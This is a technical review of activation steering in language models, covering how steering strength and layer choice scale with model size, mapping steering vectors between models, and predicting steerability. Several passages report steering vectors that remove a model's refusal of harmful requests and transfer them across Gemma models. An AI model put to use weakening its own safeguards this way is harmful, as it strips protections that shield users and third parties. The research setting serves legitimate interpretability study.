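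The simplest rule is to steer along one dimension whatever the model's size. A steering vector covers one dimension of the residual stream, whether the stream has 2,000 or 8,000. Arditi and colleagues changed refusal behaviour with a single direction in models from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, so at least one behaviour doesn't seem to need more dimensions as models grow. Using several could still help. If an engineer pushes equally far along several directions at right angles to each other, four directions give twice the total push of one, and nine give three times as much.

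### Steering several layers at once

In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) varied the number of steered layers from zero to five in Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B. They steered six traits, such as conscientiousness, and measured the change in the probability of the answer that matched the trait. They either added each layer's vector with a coefficient of 1 or divided the coefficient by √K, where K is now the number of steered layers.

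In one comparison, researchers steered the four layers of Llama that had the largest average effects when steered individually. With a coefficient of 1 at each layer, the probability of the intended answer fell by 4.0 percentage points, and the perplexity of the model's explanations rose by 143. With a coefficient of 1/√4, or one half, the probability rose by 10.1 points and perplexity rose by only 3.2. An engineer who tuned the coefficient on one layer and reused it on four would have concluded that steering more layers does not work.

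How much the pushes add up depends on whether they point the same way. For K pushes of length a, with an average cosine c between them, the length of the sum is

total push = a × √(K + K(K − 1)c)

The total is a√K if the pushes are at right angles (c = 0) and aK if they are all parallel (c = 1). The vectors from Llama's most effective layers had an average cosine of 0.65, so four of them add up to about 3.4 times one push. Dividing by √K reduces this to about 1.7 times. This estimate ignores differences in the vectors' lengths and any effect of the layers in between.

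Two models of the same size could react very differently to steering at the same number of layers. Nearly all of the severe failures, in which perplexity rose by more than 100, came from one trait in Llama at full strength. There were 30 severe failures with three layers, 261 with four and 624 with five. The layer choices that ruined Llama's output left Aya largely unaffected, and Aya's individual layers had roughly a tenth as much effect on the output scores as Llama's.

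The layer count can also be misleading because some layers do almost nothing. When Nelwan and Wicaksono searched all possible sets of three layers, a third of the best sets for Llama and 61% of those for Aya included a practically inactive layer near the bottom, so they were effectively two-layer settings. An inactive third layer added at most 0.15 percentage points, while an active one from the middle of the network added 7 to 8. The three layers that ranked highest individually were also the best set of three in only 10 of 24 cases.

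Todd and colleagues found that the number of layers matters less if the total amount added stays the same. In GPT-J, they compared adding the whole function vector at one layer with adding each head's contribution at that head's own layer. The two methods usually reached about the same accuracy, although spreading the contributions across layers worked worse for translation into French and better for past tenses.

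### Why count and strength have to move together

Suppose that each steered head adds a push of the same length in Llama 2 7B and 70B, which is plausible because heads have 128 dimensions in both, and that the pushes are at right angles. By the formula for the total push, steering 240 heads in the 70B model then produces a total push √5, or about 2.2, times as long as steering 48 heads in the 7B. If the residual stream is a sum of unrelated contributions from heads and feed-forward blocks, it is also about 2.2 times as long in the 70B model, which has about five times as many contributions. The push then has the same strength relative to the residual stream in both models, so α can stay the same if the fraction of steered heads does.

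If both models use 48 heads, the relative strength would fall by more than half in the larger one, and α would have to rise from 15 to about 34 to compensate. The 70B model with inference-time intervention built in may therefore be steered much less strongly than the 7B version. Function vectors worked in Llama 2 70B, which fits the prediction, since Todd and colleagues kept the strength at 1 and increased the number of heads.

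This prediction is an inference that depends heavily on the assumption that the pushes are at right angles to each other. If their average cosine were only 0.2, the total push from 240 heads would be 4.8 times the total from 48, and using a constant fraction of heads would steer the 70B model about twice as strongly as intended. Instead of guessing, the engineer can add up the pushes on the target model and compare the length of the sum with the length of the residual stream. Searching over head counts with that ratio fixed would show whether using more heads helps in itself or only because it makes the total push larger.

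## Can the steering vector itself be carried from a small model to a large one?

An engineer who reuses a small model's layer and strength normally still builds a new vector on the large model, but researchers have found ways to carry over the vector itself. Their experiments are also relevant to reusing layer and strength, because each one required choosing both.

### Why the numbers can't be copied

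A steering vector from a narrower model has too few numbers for a wider model's residual stream. Padding it with zeros wouldn't help, because training starts from random weights and nothing makes the hundredth number in one model represent the same thing as the hundredth in another. Separately trained models of equal width have the same problem.

Models with a common ancestor are an exception, because fine-tuning starts from existing weights and a direction can keep much of its meaning. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer that made a model better at mathematics, then copied the vectors into related models of the same width and depth. In the table, 1 is the gain a model gets from vectors trained on that model, and 0 is no gain.

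| Family | Base model's vectors in the chat model | Chat model's vectors in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.28 |

Vectors from the base model worked better in the chat model than the reverse in all three families. Results with the mathematics versions of Qwen2.5 were more erratic. Vectors from the 7B mathematics version gave the base model 0.74 of the gain it got from its own vectors, but made the chat model worse (−0.34). The median across all 14 combinations was about a third, so copying typically lost most of the benefit even between models of the same size. Some of that loss may come from the steering strength, since the vectors kept their length from the source model.

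### Fitting a map

For models of different widths, the usual method is to learn a translation from examples. The engineer runs the same text through both models and records the activations at one chosen layer in each. If the models share a tokenizer, their tokens line up, and every position gives a pair of activations, h_S from the source and h_T from the target. The engineer then finds the matrix A and the constant vector b that make

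A h_S + b ≈ h_T

as accurate as possible on average. This is called an affine map. It predicts each of the target's numbers as a weighted sum of all the source's numbers, plus a constant.

The constant cancels when the engineer maps a difference of means, h₁ − h₂:

(A h₁ + b) − (A h₂ + b) = A (h₁ − h₂)

The carried vector is therefore Av, without b.

A map from a narrow model to a wide one can't produce every possible vector in the wide one. A Gemma 2 2B vector has 2,304 numbers, so the map can reach at most 2,304 of the 3,584 dimensions in Gemma 2 9B, and it misses any part of the behaviour that the larger model represents in the rest. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) partly attribute the weaker performance of learned features after transfer to a larger model to this limit.

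Some maps take little compute to fit because they need no activations, only vectors read from the models' weights. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) used a linear map between word embeddings to carry a steering matrix from GPT2-large to models with 124 million to 6 billion parameters. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) fitted a similar map on the output vectors of 100,000 tokens and used it to steer Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models. This approach may not work in every model family. The Gemma 2 models had low similarity across sizes by Lee and colleagues' measure, although other researchers have carried vectors between them with maps fitted on activations.

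### The transferability hypothesis

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* proposes that an affine map exists between any two models that share a tokenizer and were trained on the same data. The idea is that the data contain one large set of features and each model stores a compressed version of it, so a map between models would undo the first model's compression and apply the second's. This requires both models to activate the same features on the same text, which is more plausible at some pairs of layers than at others.

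The researchers tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B and 9B with maps fitted on 10 million tokens. In one experiment, they built a vector that stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and GPT-4.1 rated 15 answers at each strength tested. The carried vector had about the same effect as one built directly on the receiving model, whether it went from small to large or large to small.

They also used 13 multiple-choice tasks, which test, for example, whether the model shows narcissism or believes that humans aren't watching it. For each task, they steered the 9B model once with its own vector and once with the 2B model's, then correlated the two sets of scores across questions. The average correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.98. These are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model leans toward different answers on different questions even without steering, so two vectors that did nothing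 would give a correlation of 1.

The experiments don't test whether the layer or the strength carries over. For the refusal vector, the researchers swept both settings in both models and fitted the map only after finding a layer that worked in each. The maps connect layer 20 of 26 in the small model to layer 20 of 42 in the large one. These layers are at relative depths of 0.77 and 0.48, although the paper recommends matching relative depths.

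Chen and colleagues connected the same two models but chose the target layer by how strongly its activations correlated with those of the source layer. This paired layer 20 in the 2B model with layer 33 in the 9B model, at a relative depth of 0.79. They used the map to transfer vectors that make the model answer in another language. Both pairings produced working vectors, so the layers may not need to match closely, though the tasks were different.

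One study measured how far along the vector a model's activations normally lie for text in the desired language, then moved every activation to that point instead of tuning a coefficient. It repeated the measurement on the target model. This avoids a search, but it requires examples of the behaviour on the target. For many languages the carried vector worked about as well as the target model's own, but for many others it had almost no effect. It tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than those for language.

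A single pair of layers may also be too restrictive. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) predicted each target layer from a learned weighted mixture of source layers. They tested this on 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The weights mostly followed relative depth but were spread over a band of neighbouring layers. When the target was the larger model, the predicted activation was closest to the correct one for 81% of prompts, compared with 69% when each target layer used only the source layer at the same relative depth. The mixtures also worked best for carrying refusal vectors between models, followed by relative-depth matching.

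### A complete steering setup, carried to 235 billion parameters

The most direct case study is *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026). Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they often recheck results that were already right. Vitenko used Qwen3 1.7B to build a steering vector that discourages this rechecking, then carried it over to three larger Qwen3 models.

Vitenko built the vector using two trained networks. One describes an activation in words, and the other turns a description back into an activation. He took 35 points in one written solution where the model was about to express doubt. At each point, he changed the description to predict the next step of the solution instead. He then turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and averaged the differences between them.

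During generation, the vector is added at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens. Its strength is relative to the current activation, so a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as the activation itself. Adding a vector that large at every token would probably ruin the text, but paragraph breaks make up only about 3 to 5% of tokens.

For each larger model, Vitenko fitted a map on about 46,700 positions from web text and written solutions. The source and target layers were both about 70% of the way through their models. The table shows the tuned strengths and the results on 400 questions from MATH, a collection of competition-style problems, and on 128 harder problems from actual competitions. The two largest models are mixtures of experts. One activates 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and the other activates 22 billion of its 235 billion.

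| Qwen3 model | Layer | Tuned relative strength | Tokens saved, MATH (%) | Change in accuracy, MATH (points) | Tokens saved, competitions (%) | Change in accuracy, competitions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 20 of 28 | 1.00 | 30.2 | −2.1 | 14.1 | −7.0 |
| 8B | 26 of 36 | 0.75 | 31.9 | −0.1 | 11.1 | −3.2 |
| 30B-A3B | 34 of 48 | 0.75 | 30.2 | −0.6 | 11.6 | −5.4 |
| 235B-A22B | 67 of 94 | 1.50 | 35.1 | −0.8 | 22.5 | −5.6 |

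The savings on MATH are similar partly because Vitenko chose each model's steering strength to match the source model's saving. He used 400 development questions, mostly school mathematics, and considered only strengths that lowered accuracy by at most 1 point and at most doubled the share of answers that hit the token limit. Among these, he chose the strength whose saving was closest to the source model's 48.8%. It is more informative that a suitable strength existed at every model size and that the savings held up on new questions.

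### Was it the vector or the map?

Adding any large vector might change the length of a model's answers, so the reductions in length need to be compared with the effect of random vectors. When Vitenko sent random vectors from the 1.7B model through the same maps, the larger models' answers became 3.5 to 7.2% longer.

He also built a difference-of-means vector from activations just before ordinary paragraphs and just before paragraphs that open with "Wait". On the 8B model, this vector saved 26.7% of tokens when built on that model and 22.0% when carried over from the 1.7B. On the 30B model, the carried-over vector reduced accuracy too much at every strength he tried, while the one built on that model saved 25.9%. Most steering vectors are differences of means, so the success of Vitenko's main vector may not extend to them.

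The main vector did better than the difference of means, even when the difference of means came from the larger model itself. But the main vector was also better on the 1.7B model, where neither had to be carried, so this doesn't show that carrying a vector is better than building one. For a closer comparison, Vitenko rebuilt the main vector from the larger models' own activations. The rebuilt vector pointed almost the same way as the carried one, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.96, and saved the same share of tokens. However, the rebuilt vector also passed through the maps, so some of this agreement was expected.

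*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) sets a stricter standard for carrying vectors between model families. It compares each vector with controls of the same length: a random vector, one at right angles to the original, and one from the wrong layer or source model. The effect counts as specific to the vector only if every control produces less than half of it.

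### The cost on hard problems

The larger models' accuracy on the MATH questions barely changed, but they answered 98 to 99% of them correctly without steering, so these questions are too easy to show whether the models still reason well. On the competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every size. The 8B model lost clearly less than the 1.7B, but the differences for the two largest models were within the margin of error.

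Weaker steering doesn't seem to solve this. Halving the strength on the 1.7B model only reduced the accuracy loss from 7.0 to 5.6 points. The vector probably suppresses useful checks along with useless ones, although Vitenko notes that his tests don't separate this from other effects of steering. An engineer who tunes on easy questions can therefore carry over a setup that looks harmless but lowers accuracy on the problems where a large model is most needed.

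### What happened to each setting

Vitenko kept the relative depth fixed. A small sweep on the 8B model found that layers 22 to 30 behaved similarly, while layer 18 was too weak. A relative depth of 0.7 was therefore good enough, with a margin of several layers on either side. The schedule, with its paragraph breaks and 256-token delay, also worked without changes.

The strength did not carry over in the same way. From the smallest model to the largest, the tuned values were 1.00, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.50. An engineer who saw only the first three would have expected about 0.75 for the 235B model, half of what the search selected. Setting the strength too high is also risky. At a strength of 2, only a third above the tuned value, the 235B model got stuck in loops and hit its token limit in 39% of its answers.

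The study doesn't report results with the strength left at 1, so the loss from carrying over that setting is unknown. It would have been a third too strong for the 8B and 30B models and a third too weak for the 235B model. Results from the 1.7B model suggest that errors of this size can make little difference. In a separate run on the same MATH questions, a strength of 0.5 saved 29.8% of tokens and a strength of 1 saved 32.2%. If the larger models respond as gradually, keeping the strength at 1 would have made little difference on any of them.

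The source value is also less precise than it appears. Vitenko's search on the 1.7B model covered strengths of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the highest was selected. A search that included higher strengths might have selected one of them, so the drop from 1.00 to 0.75 could be larger than the table shows, and the rise to 1.50 could be smaller. The two models were also tuned by different rules, since the source's strength was the one that saved the most tokens without lowering accuracy by more than 2 points.

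### Could the map have predicted the strength?

An exact map would settle the strength as well as the direction. Steering changes the small model's activation from h to h + αv, and the map translates the result into

A (h + αv) + b = (Ah + b) + αAv

Adding αv in the small model corresponds to adding αAv in the large one. Keeping α the same can change the relative strength. In the earlier conversion example, α = 1 gave a relative strength of 0.2 in the source model and 0.12 in the target. If the target's vector in that example were the mapped one, Av, then 0.12 would be the correct relative strength.

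Real maps are far from exact. On web and chat text, Vitenko's maps accounted for 44% of the variation in the 8B model's activations and 50% in the 30B model's. Adding a small neural network to the map raised these figures only to 47% and 51%, so the map being linear is not the main limitation. Much of what the larger model represents at a given layer seems to be missing from the small model's activations at the corresponding layer.

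An inexact map also gets lengths wrong. Least-squares predictions vary less than the things they predict, so a map that explains 44% of the variation would make mapped differences about a third too short on average, though the error for a given steering vector could be larger or smaller. This may be one reason most of these experiments discard the length of Av and tune or remeasure the strength on the target.

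*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026), which steers image generators, does set the strength based on the relation between the two models. It compares how both models represent the same harmless reference material, infers the relative scale of their activations, and adjusts the carried vector's length to match. The same rule would be easy to try on language models, since anyone who fits a map between two models already has the recorded activations it needs.

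### When carrying a vector is worth the trouble

Fitting a map takes longer than building an ordinary steering vector, and every new pair of models needs its own map. Each map in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* took about 200 minutes to train on one machine, while Panickssery and colleagues built a CAA vector in under five minutes on different hardware. At those speeds, a map saves time only after about 40 vectors. Less training data may be enough, since Vitenko used about 46,700 positions and Sudakov and colleagues used about a thousand conversations.

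Carrying a vector over can save compute when building it takes a lot of training. Vitenko trained his description networks on about 900,000 positions. He expects fitting maps to take much less compute than training new networks for each large model, though he didn't measure the difference. Chen and colleagues found that networks that find learned features took 30 to 50% less compute to train to high accuracy when they started from a version carried over from a smaller model.

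Some vectors can't be built on the target model without a great deal of training. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, took the difference between the activations of Qwen3 4B before and after post-training, and carried it over to a 14B version that had not been post-trained. Building this vector on the 14B model would have required post-training that model first, which the method is meant to avoid. With the transferred vector, the 14B model's accuracy on a set of mathematics questions rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, compared with 67.8% after its own post-training. Transfer from small models to large ones usually gave larger relative gains than the reverse.

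Carrying a vector over can also reduce how much harmful material an engineer has to handle. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, unsafe examples are needed only for the source model, and harmless ones are enough to connect a new target model to it.

The strength still has to be found by search. Balasubramanian and colleagues matched layers by relative depth and expressed strength relative to the activation's length, but still chose the strength by a grid search on development questions. That search can easily take more compute than the map. Testing a single strength on Vitenko's 400 development questions, with two answers per question and the 1.7B model's average of about 3,700 tokens per answer, requires generating about 3 million tokens.

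For some behaviours, a prompt is a simpler alternative. An engineer can give the same prompt to any model without needing a map or choosing a layer and strength. Telling the 1.7B model to be concise saved 34.9% of tokens on the GSM8K test, with almost no effect on accuracy. Vitenko's vector saved 45.8%.

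## If settings do not carry over, can they be predicted from measurements on the larger model?

A full search on a large model takes many runs. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) searched 18 layers at more than a dozen strengths, or about 250 combinations, for every task and model. Measurements that need less compute might replace part of such a search, but the engineer also has to know how to interpret them, for example how high a score must be before steering will work. If that threshold comes from small models, it has to hold for larger ones too.

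### Can the model already read the concept out?

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* uses a linear-accessibility score, which is calculated for each layer of a model. An engineer treats the layer as if it were the last, normalizing its residual stream and applying the output matrix that scores the next word. The score is the share of a concept's prompts for which the correct word ranks first, such as "France" for "Paris is the capital of". It requires no training, and one run per prompt gives the score for every layer, so it takes about one-thirtieth of the compute needed to steer at each layer of a 32-layer model.

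For each of up to 24 two-answer concepts, the paper compares the highest score with the largest rise in probability produced by a difference-of-means vector. The rank correlation between the two was 0.86 in Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, 0.90 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.91 in Llama 3.1 8B.

These correlations are partly due to concepts that score near zero and hardly respond to steering, because such concepts are easy to rank below the rest. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia and Gemma but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models.

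This is the only measurement discussed here with thresholds set on smaller models and then checked on larger ones. From models of 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters, the paper concluded that steering will do almost nothing when the measurement is below 0.05 and will probably work when it is above 0.1. It reports that both thresholds held on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, though it supports this with the correlations and not with a count of right and wrong predictions. It warns that still larger models may need different values.

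The lower threshold looks more reliable than the upper one. In Gemma 2 2B, steering raised the target word's probability by less than 0.01 for every tested concept that scored below 0.05. For the twelve concepts that scored above 0.1, the increase ranged from 0.006 to 0.198. The smallest increase was for odd versus even numbers, whose steering vector did not point toward the word "odd" in the output matrix.

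A small model can also screen concepts for a large one. Scores from Qwen2.5 1.5B predicted the steering effects in Llama 3.1 8B with a correlation of 0.85, so an engineer could drop unpromising concepts before running the large model. But the small model can't be too small. Within the Pythia family, the correlation between a model's own scores and its steering effects was only 0.42 at 160M parameters, compared with 0.86 at 6.9B.

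The score is less useful for choosing a layer. It worked well for factual concepts, as long as the engineer left out the final layer. For geography, the final layer of Gemma 2 2B had the highest score, but steering there had almost no effect. The score also stayed at zero through the first 70 to 80% of the layers in the transformers tested. In three of Raj's four models, the best layers for behaviours such as sycophancy were much earlier in the network. Sycophancy has no single correct next word, so the score probably can't identify the best layer for it. The score also doesn't indicate what steering strength to use.

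### How far apart are the examples?

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use a measurement that suits such behaviours better. They compare the length of the difference-of-means vector v with the spread of the activations it came from:

signal-to-noise ratio = (length of v)² / (variance with the behaviour + variance without it)

A group's variance is the average squared distance of its activations from their mean. If v has a length of 10 and each group has a variance of 400, the ratio is 10²/(400 + 400), or 0.125. The engineer already has to record these activations to build v, so calculating the ratio requires no additional data.

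Bhattarai and Alhanai tested it on 38 sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured steerability as the rate at which the model's preference for the intended answer grows with α. The table gives the correlation between the ratio and steerability across all combinations of question set and layer.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4B: 0.81 | 14B: 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B: 0.81 | 12B: 0.82 |
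| Llama 3 | 3B: 0.75 | 8B: 0.69 |

The ratio predicts steerability about equally well at both sizes, but a ratio of 0.125 may correspond to different steerability in each. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test a threshold from a smaller model on a larger one.

Part of the correlation may arise because a longer v both raises the ratio and pushes harder at the same α. But in a simulation where the researchers knew the true direction of the behaviour, the ratio closely followed how well v matched it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found a similar link across 36 sets of questions. Where the two groups overlapped along v, steering was weaker and moved more answers the wrong way.

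This is consistent with the finding that a classifier can recognize a concept at layers where steering fails. A classifier can use any direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, and one of them nearly always separates the examples, whereas the ratio is calculated only for the vector that the engineer will add.

### Crowded features are easier to steer

For learned features, *Look Before You Steer* proposes measuring the average cosine similarity between each feature's direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours, which doesn't require running the language model. The researchers then steered with each feature at strengths up to 20 and recorded the smallest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

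Features in crowded neighbourhoods usually needed a smaller coefficient, probably because a push along one direction also pushes along similar ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal as the neighbours of other features. In the table, a more negative correlation means that crowding predicts the coefficient better.

| Model | Relative depth | Correlation between crowding and required coefficient | Features that never reached the target |
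|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.77 | −0.29 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.85 | −0.51 | 27% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 | −0.13 (not significant) | No reliable figure |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | −0.55 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.86 | −0.33 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | −0.19 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | −0.22 | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.50 | About 0 | 13% |

The measurement is less predictive near the output. It predicted nothing at a relative depth of 0.92 in the 2B model, where steering itself broke down. At 0.86 in the 9B model, it still ranked the features that responded, but less well than at 0.48.

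Even where it works, crowding only ranks the features. When the researchers tried to predict the size of the coefficient, they explained at most 7% of its variation. An engineer could use crowding to decide which features to try first, but would still have to search for each feature's coefficient.

The researchers did not carry a threshold from one model to another. Doing so would require feature sets of similar size, because crowding can change with the size of the set. In the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, average crowding rose from 0.19 to 0.32 when they switched from about 16,000 features to about 65,000. With sets of equal size, the averages in the 2B and 9B models were close, at 0.19 and 0.21.

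### Testing the vector's weak points

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* examines what happens when the steering vector changes slightly. The researchers chose a word that signals the intended behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and used its negative log-probability as a loss. They measured the curvature of this loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the vector moves in a given direction. A tiny change in a sharp (high-curvature) direction can have a large and erratic effect, while one in a flat direction has a small but consistent effect.

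The test covered 36 combinations of three models (7 to 8 billion parameters), four behaviours and three layers. Steering with only the part of the vector along the 15 sharpest directions moved between 53% and 100% of prompts the wrong way. This part typically made up 1 to 5% of the vector's squared length. Removing it improved the generated text in all 25 comparisons. At layer 13 of Mistral 7B, for example, the score for positive sentiment rose from 0.67 to 0.97.

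The test can also reveal a vector that points the wrong way, which searching over positive strengths cannot fix. At layer 19 of Mistral, a vector meant to make the model disagree honestly with misconceptions shifted the answer by −0.028, while the part of it along the flattest directions shifted the answer by +0.317. The researchers built each vector from only 20 pairs of examples, whereas the original CAA recipe used hundreds, so such reversals may be less common with better vectors.

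Finding the sharp directions took 960 gradient calculations per layer (40 rounds of 24), or about 40 seconds on one graphics processor. If the time grows in proportion to model size, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about six minutes per layer and nearly eight hours for 80 layers, so the test is better suited to checking a few candidate layers than to scanning them all. The researchers did not try the test across model sizes or propose a threshold for acceptable curvature.

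### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

None of these measurements gives a steering strength. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) predict whether a given strength will work after generating only six tokens of the answer. They collected 1.4 million steered answers from three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters and had another language model label each answer as steered too weakly, successfully or too strongly. They trained a classifier to predict the label from how steering changed the activations during the first six tokens.

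With difference-of-means vectors, the classifier had a macro-F1 score of about 0.72 out of 1 on concepts it had not seen in training. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to the three outcomes and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The classifier correctly labeled 87 to 93% of the answers with too much steering, but it labeled 20 to 37% of the successful answers as having too little.

Fan and colleagues used these predictions to rank 45 strengths for each prompt, and generated full answers only for the most promising. They found a working strength about 98% as often as when they tried all 45, and generated 11% as much text. Some of this saving came from stopping at the first success. When they tried strengths from weakest to strongest without a classifier and stopped when one worked, they generated roughly 28% as much text as when they tried all 45.

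They did not train the classifier on one model and use it on another. This would be worth trying because the most informative features were angles between activations and the steering vector, which mean the same thing at any model width.

*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) uses a simpler rule, picking the largest strength that keeps the KL divergence from the unsteered model below a limit.

### Learning which layer to steer

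In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) trained a small network to choose a layer for each prompt. They had found that the best layer for each question averaged 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama 2 7B and 6.5 layers away in Qwen1.5 14B. A perfect choice for every question would have raised average steerability by 55% in the Llama model and 86% in the Qwen model. The trained selector, though imperfect, consistently did better than a fixed layer in both models.

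Training the selector still requires a search on the large model, because its training data come from steering that model at every layer on hundreds of questions. The selector also predicts a layer number, so using a small model's selector on a deeper model would require converting that number, perhaps through relative depth. Gadgil and colleagues did not test this.

Nelwan and Wicaksono trained a similar network to choose three layers for each prompt. On questions with room for improvement, it achieved 93% of the gain from an exhaustive search in Llama 3 8B and 66% in Aya Expanse 8B. They also tested a simpler method that used one fixed set of three layers when the intended answer was probably "yes" and another when it was probably "no". It did as well as the network or better in 19 of 24 comparisons, so much of the benefit came from predicting which answer to push toward.

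Finding the best fixed sets took far more runs than training the network. When Nelwan and Wicaksono gave both methods the same budget, the fixed sets did better in all 12 comparisons in Aya but did worse in 8 of 12 in Llama. That budget was still 6,400 steered runs per trait, because they steered each of 32 layers separately on 200 questions. The same procedure would take 16,000 runs per trait on an 80-layer model.

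### Select, freeze, then confirm

No measurement fully replaces the search, so the engineer needs a reliable way to select a setting and check it. Raj's November 2026 study is a good example because it keeps selecting a setting strictly separate from checking it.

Raj first chose the layer, using only questions about the behaviour. At that layer, Raj measured how each strength affected accuracy on three benchmarks and calculated a lower confidence bound for each change, which is a cautious estimate of how large the loss could be. Raj allowed a strength only if all three bounds kept the loss within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then took the allowed strength with the largest effect on the behaviour, froze the setting, and tested it on fresh questions. If the setting failed this test, Raj did not replace it.

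Each budget applied to 56 cases, one for each combination of four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions. When no strength was both useful and allowed, Raj left the model unsteered.

| Budget | Cases with steering | Kept the effect and stayed within budget | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The effects on behaviour held up on fresh questions, where the average gain in probability was 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the selection questions. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect, so nearly all the failures were on the benchmarks.

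A harmless setting can easily fail a test this strict. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 4% of 1,500 questions, and helps as often as it hurts. The lower bound is then about 1 point below the measured change, so the setting would fail a 1-point budget about half the time on each benchmark. *LocUS* (2026) instead applies its limit to the measured score, which must be at least 99% of the unsteered model's score on MMLU, and requires that perplexity no more than double. A limit on the measured score is easier to meet, but it protects less against a setting that scored well on the selection questions by chance.

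Settings chosen under the 3-point budget still harmed other abilities. They raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.6% on average, in addition to the losses on school mathematics. In free-form answers, steering toward hallucination and steering away from it both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. When Raj steered Llama 3.1 away from refusal, 7 of 24 answers had not finished after 4,096 tokens.

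Raj's study provides a procedure that an engineer can repeat on a larger model, but it does not test transfer across sizes. All four models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Raj built the vectors and selected the settings separately for each.

### A worked move to a larger model

In this example with invented figures, an engineer wants to reduce sycophancy in a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. A search on a 32-layer model from the same family, with 8 billion parameters, selected layer 13 and a relative strength of 0.2. Vitenko took a similar approach with the Qwen3 models, keeping the relative depth and retuning the strength.

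To convert the strength, the engineer builds a steering vector at every layer of the large model, which takes one pass over the examples, and records the typical length of the residual stream. The engineer then calculates α separately for each layer. At layer 33, the vector has a length of 15 and the stream a length of 120, so a relative strength of 0.2 means α = 0.2 × 120 / 15 = 1.6.

The engineer maps the layer to the larger model by keeping its relative depth, which gives layer 33. The engineer then tests every fourth layer within 0.2 of that depth, nine candidates from layer 17 to layer 49, by steering each at a relative strength of 0.2 on 300 questions. Layer 29 does best, followed by layer 33.

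The engineer then searches nearby settings, first trying relative strengths of 0.1, 0.14, 0.28 and 0.4 at both layers, for eight more runs, and then testing layers 27 and 31 at the best strength. That makes 19 runs in total, and layer 29 remains the best. If the best setting had been at the edge of the range, such as layer 49 or a strength of 0.4, the engineer would have extended the search. The engineer keeps the strength below the level at which text degenerates, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues advise.

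*Check the side effects.* The engineer runs the benchmarks on the unsteered model and on three strengths at layer 29.

| Relative strength | Reduction in sycophantic answers (points) | Worst benchmark: measured change (points) | Worst benchmark: lower bound (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 11 | −0.4 | −1.5 |
| 0.20 | 17 | −1.2 | −2.5 |
| 0.28 | 20 | −2.6 | −4.1 |

With a loss budget of 3 points, the engineer chooses 0.20 over 0.28 because the true loss at 0.28 could be over 4 points, even though the measured loss is under 3. The engineer then freezes the setting and tests it on new questions, some long answers, and at least one ability that the budget didn't cover.

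*Compare with a wider search.* The table counts the runs on the sycophancy questions, steering in one direction only.

| Search on the large model | Runs |
|---|---|
| All 80 layers at five strengths | 400 |
| Raj's method: all layers at one strength, then nine layers at three more | 107 |
| Every fourth layer of the whole model, then the same refinement | 30 |
| Narrow search based on the small model | 19 |

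The narrow search takes 88 fewer runs than Raj's method, a reduction of 82%. But the small model accounts for little of this reduction. Raj's method takes 59 runs on the small model, which use about as much compute as 7 on the large one and bring the narrow search's total to 26. Testing every fourth layer of the large model takes 30 runs without a small model, if the engineer can guess a reasonable relative strength. If the engineer has to try three strengths at each of those 20 layers, the total rises to 70, and the small model becomes much more useful.

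The benchmarks reduce the saving further because both methods need them. With test sets the size of Raj's, the four selection runs and two final runs take about 26,000 questions. The narrow search adds 5,700 questions, whereas Raj's search would add 32,100, so the narrow search reduces the total number of questions run on the large model by about 45%.

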